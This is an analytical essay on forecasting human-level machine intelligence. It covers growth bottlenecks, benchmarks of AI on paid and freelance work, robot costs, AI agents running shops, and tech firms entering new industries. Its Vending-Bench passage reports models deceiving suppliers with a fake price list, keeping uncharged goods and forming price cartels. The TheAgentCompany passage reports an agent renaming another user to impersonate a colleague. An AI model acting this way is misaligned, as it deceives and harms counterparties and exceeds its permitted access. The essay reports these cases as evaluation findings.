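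Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that their formula assumes unlimited machine work. If AI adds only nine times as much work as people did before, output can't rise more than 10-fold, even with full automation. They add that the increase could be too slow for growth to become explosive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Another reply is that people can work around a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* considers AI limited to work that needs only a computer and an internet connection, which it estimates at 34% of US job tasks. In its pessimistic case, where σ = 0.5, the US economy would still double, and with a σ of 10 it would grow more than 10-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a factor of about 1.5 for the pessimistic case. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that half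 the displaced remote workers move into other jobs, which adds about a quarter to the staff there and brings the factor to roughly 1.9.

The case for such a high σ comes mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9%, which suggests that remote work can replace a lot of in-person work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to the analysis's author, objects that the tasks people moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that government stimulus supported output. Both objections are strong. Replacing a company's meetings with video calls doesn't show whether software could replace its warehouse staff. Epoch AI concedes that the pandemic may show only that many tasks could already be done remotely, but argues that automating those tasks would then also have a large effect.

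Workarounds are more convincing when they change how a result is achieved. Jones and Tonetti's model includes such changes. For example, farmers still till the soil, but they have gone from hand tools to oxen to tractors. A task may therefore look like a permanent bottleneck only because people describe it by its current method. Some bottlenecks can't be worked around this way, because customers want a person or the law requires one. A law requiring a doctor to approve each prescription can limit a hospital indefinitely, although a legislature could repeal it quickly.

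Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than they consider. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) doesn't deny that growth could become very fast, but argues that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the gains. Harm might come sooner, since one AI system that excels at hacking could damage the whole financial system by breaking a single link.

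### Growth, profit and the remaining tests

Very fast growth doesn't require HLMI. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, output rises 100-fold while people still do a tenth of all tasks. Growth would average more than 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold, if the rise took 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US growth reaches 15% in 2030 with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and no advance in robotics. The scenario isn't a prediction, but it shows that under standard economic assumptions, growth can reach half of Davidson's threshold with machines far short of HLMI.

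HLMI doesn't guarantee fast growth either. Governments might ban the machines from most work, or there might be too few chips to run them.

Growth and the tech company singularity are almost independent. Thousands of specialised companies, each using AI in its own trade, could produce 30% growth without any of them being able to lead another industry. A fully general company might not raise growth, because it might choose not to use its ability, or might take over an industry by buying the leading producer, which would not in itself increase output.

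A fully general company would probably pass the reported profit test, because it could enter the most profitable industry, though Critch's definition allows a company to lead an industry while losing money. A company can pass the profit test without being fully general, because it can earn $100 billion from one successful product.

FAOL and HLMI are the closest pair, and the order of the questions may partly explain why researchers date them so differently. Before dating FAOL, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of a hard case may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in general.

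AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP defines it, could easily arrive without HLMI. HLMI without AGI is less likely but still possible, because machines that met the definition of HLMI inside a lab wouldn't count as AGI until the lab put them on sale.

### What would settle the disagreements

The disagreement about the last tasks is mostly about σ. Total growth will be a poor guide to it for a long time, because Jones and Tonetti's scenarios look the same for decades if automation keeps its historical pace. A better guide would be spending on a fixed set of tasks that AI already does, such as translation, as the price falls. The set has to stay fixed because total spending on AI could rise just from AI taking over new tasks. Bottlenecks are strong if customers spend a falling share of their money on the work AI makes cheap and wages rise for people doing the remaining tasks. They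 are weak if the share rises. Epoch AI compares agriculture, which became far more productive and shrank to 1–2% of the US economy, with textiles, which became more productive and grew into a key part of Britain's.

Physical work separates LEAP's AGI from HLMI by definition, but people also disagree about how much it matters in practice. Epoch AI found that only 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks in the remote category, so AI without robots would leave most jobs partly intact. In the formula for a single company, doing 34% of the work 100 times faster makes the company only 1.5 times as productive. Korinek and colleagues also expect physical tasks to slow down research so much that faster innovation adds less than 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. Drug development would be a good test once AI does nearly all the analysis and planning.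 Physical work is a real bottleneck if laboratories then produce hardly any more successful drugs, but not if the number of drugs multiplies because better planning makes most experiments unnecessary.

How far money and staff can make up for the machines' weaknesses matters much more for a company than for an economy. An economy short of electricians has to train more or build machines that can do the work, which takes years, while a single company can hire electricians from its competitors within weeks by offering higher pay. A tech company singularity could therefore come well before explosive growth. The best evidence would be an AI company entering an industry it knows little about. If it hired specialists for whatever its machines couldn't do and soon caught up with the leaders, that would show that staff can fill the gaps. If it had the people and the money and still failed, the reason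 would show what money can't buy, such as a permit or years of customers' trust.

Whether HLMI would produce a general company depends largely on whether one company gets it well before the others. A lead of six months would probably be too short, because competitors would have the same machines halfway through the year that Critch allows. Observers can track how long other developers take to match the best system, and how far the price of AI services stays above the cost of running them. If other developers catch up within a few weeks and prices are close to cost, that would suggest HLMI will spread to everyone. A tech company singularity would be much more likely if catching up took two years, or if the leading developer stopped selling its best systems and used them in its own businesses.

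## How much paid work AI can do now, and at what cost

HLMI strictly covers every task, and nobody can test machines on all of them, but several research groups have tested them on large samples of paid work. In autumn 2025, the best AI systems did usable work on about 70% of the 90-minute tasks in one sample, which were written tasks that came with all the necessary information. They did usable work on only 2.5% of the projects in another sample, which called for finished products that clients buy from freelancers, such as videos and 3D models.

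### Written tasks, scored by people who know the job

The 70% figure comes from Mertens and colleagues, who have the broadest sample. They used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a language model could save a worker on tasks in the O\*NET catalogue, and kept the tasks where the estimate was at least 10%. For 6,648 of these tasks they collected 12,078 examples, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. In over 60,000 evaluations, people with experience of the job scored the responses from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge them.

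| Score | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Needs edits, or a fresh start | 40% |
| 7 | Usable as it is, but only minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

The usual summary of these results, a 60% success rate, counts every response that scored at least 7. HLMI requires machines to do the work better than people, and only 27% of the responses were better than an average worker's. That comparison is a little too strict, because workers don't always beat the average either. A fair test would also have had the evaluators score human responses to the same examples. Still, half of the responses were worse than an average worker's, so the models as a group clearly weren't better than workers.

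The 41 models include small and old ones. The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 did at least minimally sufficient work on 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and the best in the third quarter of 2025 did so on over 70%. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task, or 78–91% if the work must be better than an average worker's. They regard this as a fast scenario because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as before.

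The sample covers only the written part of each job. Success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in law, at 49.8%, but the 69% is for tasks such as writing up a repair, not doing it. The models had to answer in at most 700 words, and the prompt contained all the information they needed, so they didn't have to open files or ask a colleague what the client wanted. In many offices, finding information takes longer than writing it down, so the success rate for a whole job could be much lower.

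### Whole projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests AI on complete freelance projects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI run it. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, video, audio, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

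An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files that came with it. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Ties count as successes, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that AI does the work better than people.

The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. With only 240 projects, chance could move a score near 40% by about six percentage points either way, so it could explain the gap between Opus and Astra but not Fable's lead.

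Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better test conditions rather than more capable models. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models could spend $50 and Fable 5 could spend $150, with up to 24 hours and over 30 professional applications. One agent kept revising its work while a second criticised each draft. An employer could set up the same arrangement, so the higher scores still reflect what AI can do.

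### Why the scores differ so much

A model can go wrong in far more ways when it makes a finished product than when it writes a 700-word answer. In Scale AI's analysis of early failures, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files. Some had several problems. In other failed projects, the design of a house changed from one view to the next.

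An agent's measured performance also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It will meet 90% of the requirements on average, but it will meet all ten in only 35% of projects, so a client who needs all ten will reject most of the work.

Results from the research group Epoch AI fit this pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. So a model can do about two thirds of what an employer asks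 for and still fall short of the standard for employees.

In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 US occupations, professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. The RLI also compares finished AI work with a professional's, but many of its commissions require design, video or 3D software, so a model that writes excellent reports but struggles to operate a drawing program would do much better on GDPval. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole profession.

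Some GDPval figures from 2026 can't be compared with the RLI because they don't measure how often a model beats a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,861 on GDPval-AA v2, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. This is an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players, and a lead of 100 points means that judges should prefer Opus to Fable about 64% of the time.

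The RLI also excludes work that involves talking to clients, and projects whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures their ability in human working time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software and research.

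A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of under four minutes. An employer who gave GPT-5 two-hour tasks would get bad work almost half the time, and someone would have to check which results were bad.

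The horizons have since grown quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure was 1.5 hours.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026), but in a progress report that February it described even the larger collection as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

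A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also means the 95% figure for GPT-5 is very rough.

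Outside software, the length of a task may matter much less. Mertens and colleagues found that making a written task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the curve was four times as steep. On the RLI, success doesn't fall with length at all. But in a January 2026 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude does worse on tasks that would take a person longer.

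Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of work explains much of the difference. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, often have one right answer, while many office tasks have several acceptable ones. Whatever the reason, a three-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that AI can do any three-hour job. The last obstacles to HLMI may also be short tasks. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled person can do quickly but current models still can't do.

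### Physical work

HLMI includes physical work, which the definitions of LEAP and Metaculus leave out. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours. But according to the Spanish newspaper El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), robots can do about half of all physical tasks only in surroundings built for them, such as assembly lines. They can't do another 26% anywhere, usually because they lack the dexterity or balance.

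Driving and warehouse jobs are the most exposed to robots, while today's robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers. *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reports that the study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do. The estimate is therefore based partly on an AI system's assessments rather than on tests of robots doing the 19,000 tasks.

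Direct tests cover far fewer tasks, but they show that general language models are becoming able to control robots. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes an Anthropic video in which robots controlled by Claude Fable 5.2 solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture, though viewers can't tell how many attempts failed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically for robots.

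A simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery packaging and people who get in the way. Google DeepMind has gone further with a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, where its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model sorted parts with a success rate of 96%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Whether 96% is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that handles 100 parts an hour would fail on about four of them, which hardly matters if it can pick up the part again, but matters a lot if each failure stops the line.

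For much physical work, price is a bigger obstacle than ability. Anthropic finds robots cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few jobs a robot does more cheaply, at $45,400 a year against $49,000 for a worker, El Español reports. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, a robot costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as a person. All of these robots fail HLMI's cost test by a wide margin, though the packing robot would pass LEAP's looser test if that test covered physical work.

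Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. El Español gives the past rate as 3% a year. At that rate, a robot that costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take about 44 years to become as cheap, assuming wages stay the same. If prices fell by 15% a year, it would take about eight years.

Better AI could also lower the cost without cheaper hardware. Robot cleaners are often slower than people, according to Dagens PS, and a robot that learned to clean four times as fast would cost a quarter as much per room. So forty years is probably too long an estimate if AI control of robots keeps improving as it did between the last two versions of Fable.

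### What the work costs once someone has checked it

AI is often cheap to run for work done at a computer. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a code change is good enough to add to a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on this test at the "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5, at its maximum setting, cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score, even though Anthropic charges half as much per unit of text for Opus. At its own maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting.

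These figures leave out the reviewer's time. Fable's published score on the test is 49.1%, at a setting above "High". Suppose that 40% of the $6.72 attempts are good enough, and that a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt. An accepted change then costs

(6.72 + 25) / 0.4 = $79.30,

or about 48 minutes of the programmer's time. Without the review it would cost only $16.80. The AI is worth using for any change that would take the programmer longer than 48 minutes, but most of the money still goes to a person.

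For freelance projects, the comparison depends on the price of the project. Suppose a company gives every project to an AI agent first, and hires a freelancer if the agent fails. An average project costs $633 from a freelancer. If each attempt costs the full $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5, and 15.8% of attempts succeed, the company pays

150 + 0.842 × 633 = $683

per project, more than if it had hired the freelancer in the first place. With Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% and the same spending, the cost falls to $522, which leaves $111 for checking. In only four months, trying the AI first would have gone from a waste of money to a possible saving.

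For the median project, priced at $200, the same approach costs $267 even with free checking, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. If an attempt cost only $50, the total would be $167, leaving $33 for checking. These calculations assume that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, which would make the results more favorable to AI.

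Companies can't yet save much by having AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but it accepted far too much of newer models' work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved. One of these GPT-5.5 projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which is one of the things AI agents are worst at. Newer models may well make better judges, but in July 2026 a client who wanted reliable work still needed a person to check it.

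### Where machines meet the definition

For particular kinds of work, machines now meet one or two of HLMI's conditions.

| Kind of work | Better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained written tasks | 27% of responses, from models up to 2025 | Very probably, though Mertens and colleagues didn't measure it | Yes, once someone has gathered the information |
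| Changes to software | Unclear; about half are good enough to use | Yes for longer tasks, even with review | Not while a person has to review them |
| Freelance projects at a computer | At least as good in 41.3% | Sometimes, for expensive projects | Not while a person has to check the result |
| Packing by hand | Unclear | Yes, by about 7% | Yes, in a suitable warehouse |
| Welding, cleaning, dishwashing | At most for parts of the job | No | For parts of the job |
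| Nursing, general repair | No | No | No |

Cheaper AI would do little to bring machines closer to HLMI in computer work. If Fable 5.2 were free, an accepted software change in the example above would still cost $62.50, because the programmer would still have to review every attempt. If Fable's success rate doubled to 80% instead, the cost would fall to about $40. If it became reliable enough for the company to stop checking its work, the cost would fall to a few dollars, and Fable would also be working unaided.

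## Whether an AI company can enter and lead any industry

No study has directly tested whether a company could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, but the available evidence covers parts of that ability. Experiments in which AI agents run a shop or a simulated business show how much of a company's management machines can do. When a technology company enters an unfamiliar industry, the outcome depends on all its resources, including staff and money, but hardly any company has tried to lead a new industry within a year.

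### Shops run by AI agents

In early 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic, it lost money. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of soft drinks, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers, and for a time told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

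Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models largely eliminated loss-making weeks, while the business expanded to New York and London. The agent running the business could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

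Some of the improvement came because customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved purchases. An office refrigerator has few of the costs of an ordinary shop.

In April 2026, Andon Labs tried having an AI agent run an ordinary shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to the agent, Luna, which was built on Claude. Luna chose the stock, hired painters and interviewed staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that people signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna fired a worker who had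 been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

After five months, $60,000 of the money was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGate who visited on a sunny afternoon, found no other customers, and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. That is about $15,000 a month, which would cover the rent and two full-time workers at $20 an hour but leave almost nothing for stock, so the estimate makes sense only if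 it means income after paying suppliers.

A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had similar troubles. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the job offers on its own. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that both the shop and the café were still losing money in September. The company blames high rent and wages, says the agents have improved with each new model, and expects both businesses to make a profit eventually.

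These losses are weak evidence about how close a tech company singularity is. Critch's definition lets a company use as many human managers as it likes, the founders of Andon Labs didn't expect the shop to make much money, and plenty of shops run by people lose money in their first months. The mistakes are more informative. Luna could hire, buy and set prices, which are most of the separate tasks in running a shop, but it still stocked the shop with things few people wanted. A company whose AI has this weakness can enter retail only by hiring experienced retailers, which any rich company could do without AI.

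### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs also measures business ability in a simulation, where it can give every model the same conditions. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business.

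Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for its cheaper GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Running Astra for the year cost $810 in fees, and Sol cost $104. After subtracting fees and the initial $500, Sol made $13,824, almost as much as Astra's $14,205. In any real business of this size, wages would be much higher than the AI's running costs.

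According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. The figure is a calculation, not the score of a person who played the game. The best score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that rate a model would match the estimate in nearly five years.

A model that is good at office work may still be poor at business. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the two best models at doing the work of Epoch AI's staff, but it finished the simulated year with $5,422, about a third of Astra's total.

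Some models also made money in ways that would get a real company into trouble. Opus 5.5 bargained with a new supplier using a fake price list from a previous distributor, which it made by cutting the prices it had paid by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. When several models competed at one location, the older Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Simulated suppliers don't sue or warn one another, so these scores may overstate what the models would earn honestly. But Astra had the highest score and never lied to suppliers, so dishonesty evidently isn't necessary for doing well.

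*TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu, Song and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tests agents in a setting closer to a larger firm than a vending machine business is. It simulates a small software company with its own files, websites and chat system, in which other language models play the colleagues. Agents attempt 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and personnel. The best agent completed 24% of them in the first results and 30% in a 2025 update. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, which many people would find easier. When one agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system, it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

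These results are old by the standards of AI, and current models would very probably do much better. But the study identifies a weakness that matters for entering an industry. Much of a company's knowledge isn't written down, so an agent has to find out which employees to ask. A newcomer to an industry also has to find out whom to ask among customers, suppliers and officials it has never dealt with.

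### Technology companies in unfamiliar industries

Several technology companies have recently moved into industries that depend on much more than software.

| Company and industry | Time taken | Money | Position reached | Competitor or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI chips | 15 months from starting the design to using the chips, in 2015 | Undisclosed | One of the largest, but behind Nvidia | Uses the chips itself and rents them out |
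| Xiaomi, cars | Three years from announcement to first deliveries, in 2024 | $10 billion pledged over ten years | Under 0.5% of world car sales in 2025 | Competitor |
| Waymo, taxis | 11 years to a driverless service open to the public, in 2020 | Over $11 billion raised by the end of 2024 | Ahead in US driverless taxis, with a tiny share of all taxi rides | Mostly a competitor |
| Isomorphic Labs, drugs | Founded in 2021, with no approved drug yet | $600 million raised in 2025 | No drug sales | Sells research to drug companies and develops its own drugs |

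Google came closest to Critch's one-year limit. It could do so because it was its own first customer, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to switch, and because it left the manufacturing of its chips to companies that already had factories. Persuading outsiders took far longer. Anthropic didn't agree to use up to a million of the chips until October 2025, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and Nvidia was still well ahead then.

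Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household electronics, is probably the best recent example of a technology company succeeding in an old industry. It could draw on China's many suppliers of batteries and car parts, and it sold its first cars under the production licence of an established carmaker, BAIC. Using another company's licence is one way to avoid waiting for a slow permit, and it required neither a takeover nor better technology. Even so, after almost five years Xiaomi was far from leading the industry. It delivered over 400,000 cars in 2025, in a world market of about 90 million.

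Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads its field, but the field hardly existed when Waymo started. Whether Waymo counts as a world leader therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the industry.

According to the mining objection, AI companies would sell their services to established firms. Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, comes closest to this pattern. In January 2024 it agreed to do research for the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, for $82.5 million up front and far more if the research succeeds. Google DeepMind's robot trial at Mercedes-Benz follows the same pattern, since Mercedes-Benz still makes and sells the cars. But Xiaomi and Waymo chose to compete directly, so the cases don't show that selling to established firms is always the better business. Selling to them seems most attractive where a newcomer would otherwise have to wait years for its first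 sale.

All four companies entered their industries before current AI models existed, and none of them devoted all its resources to leading within a year. A company that had automated most of its engineering might have needed much less time than Xiaomi's three years. The cases are better evidence about which parts of entry are slow than about how fast a future company could be.

### What money and talent achieved without AI

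Apple worked on a car for about ten years and cancelled the project in February 2024. The New York Times reported that it cost more than $10 billion, roughly what Xiaomi had pledged for its own car business. Apple had more money than any carmaker and could hire almost any engineer it wanted, but more hiring would not have fixed its leaders' indecision. They changed their minds several times about whether to build a fully self-driving car or a more ordinary electric one.

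Amazon, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and the bank JPMorgan Chase announced Haven in January 2018 to improve health care and lower its cost for their more than one million employees. They closed it in early 2021. The founders had plenty of money and hired a well-known surgeon, Atul Gawande, to run it. But even a million people spread across the United States are a small share of the patients in any one city, so Haven had little power to make hospitals lower their prices. The three companies also continued with separate health projects.

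Estimating a base rate would require a list of every attempt, including the ones few people remember, so two famous failures aren't enough. But none of these six ventures, including the successful ones, led an established industry within a year, and only Google had a working product after about a year. Someone who expects a tech company singularity soon therefore has to expect AI to change what companies can do, instead of just making rich companies richer.

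AI might well have helped Apple and Haven in different ways. Cheap, fast engineering would have let Apple build both versions of its car and compare them. Haven needed more bargaining power, which comes from having many customers in one place, and a better model can't directly supply those customers.

Buying a company is much faster than building one. Amazon announced its $13.7 billion purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods in June 2017 and completed it ten weeks later. This made Amazon a sizeable grocer but not the leading one, since Walmart sells far more groceries. If takeovers count, the main obstacle is therefore whether the leading company is for sale, rather than the time limit.

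### Steps that don't shrink to a year

Drug development shows how unevenly AI speeds up an industry. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It announced the candidate, now called rentosertib, in early 2021. Trials in people followed, and the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, usually the last large trial before approval, received a dose in September 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

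So if approval comes in 2030, the search for the drug will have taken a year and a half, and everything after it about nine years. Even if AI had found the drug in a day, approval would come only a year and a half sooner. Regulators could shorten some of the waits between trials, but patients have to take the drug for long enough to show whether their lungs deteriorate more slowly. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. A company would then have more successes per trial, but it still wouldn't have a drug to sell in the first year.

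Construction times vary much more. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it knew more about building such factories than anyone else. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first large data center, in Memphis, in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory instead of building a new one. Money can buy that kind of speed where suitable buildings and machines already exist, but a newcomer to chipmaking would find very few empty chip factories.

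Critch's phrase "essentially any" allows for some of these exceptions, but they add up quickly. Suppose a company has to be able to lead 45 industries out of a list of 50, which leaves room for five exceptions. Prescription drugs, medical devices, passenger aircraft, chip manufacturing, mining, electric power and banking already make seven, since all involve a long trial, a slow approval or a plant that takes years to build. Allowing more exceptions would leave out large industries that many others depend on.

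A longer time limit would remove some of the exceptions. Five years is enough to build a chip factory, but not to develop a drug and bring it to market. The limit could also exclude time spent waiting for a legally required trial or review. This would suit a banking licence, where the delay reflects the authorities' caution more than the company's ability. It suits drugs less well, because a company that hasn't finished its trials doesn't yet know whether it has a product. It seems more honest to keep the one-year limit and accept that the threshold may be out of reach without takeovers than to exclude waiting time for every industry that turns out to be slow.

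### A measurable version of the test

To measure progress towards a fully general company, forecasters would have to settle the points Critch left open. The following rules are one reasonable way to settle them.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Industries | 50, listed in advance and together covering most of world output; the company must be able to lead 45 |
| Leadership | Among the three largest sellers in the world, by orders in the twelfth month |
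| Time | 12 months from the board's decision |
| Takeovers | The company may hire people and buy equipment, but may not buy a firm with more than 1% of the industry's sales |
| Cost | Prices must cover the full cost of filling the orders |
| Staff | No limit, but the company reports how many people it employs per $1 million of sales |

Orders in the twelfth month are a fairer measure than sales over the whole year. If a newcomer's monthly sales rise in equal steps from zero to $1 billion, it sells about $6.5 billion in its first year, while a rival that sells $1 billion every month sells $12 billion. The cost rule stops a company from gaining its position by selling at a loss. Reporting the staff helps show whether a company leads because it has better machines or because it hired half the industry's workers.

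The list of industries needs to be fairly coarse. If it counted driverless taxis as a separate industry, a company could lead an industry by inventing it.

Observers would have to judge from the few industries that a company enters. Even if outsiders drew these at random, instead of letting the company choose, a few successes would prove little. Suppose a company could lead only 44 of the 50 industries, one too few. The chance that it would succeed in three drawn at random is

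(44/50) × (43/49) × (42/48) = 68%.

It would need 19 successes in a row before that chance fell below 5%. Failures are more informative, since six failures after a serious effort would show that the company doesn't qualify. But a company that gives up after four months hasn't made a serious effort, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it couldn't succeed or found something better to do.

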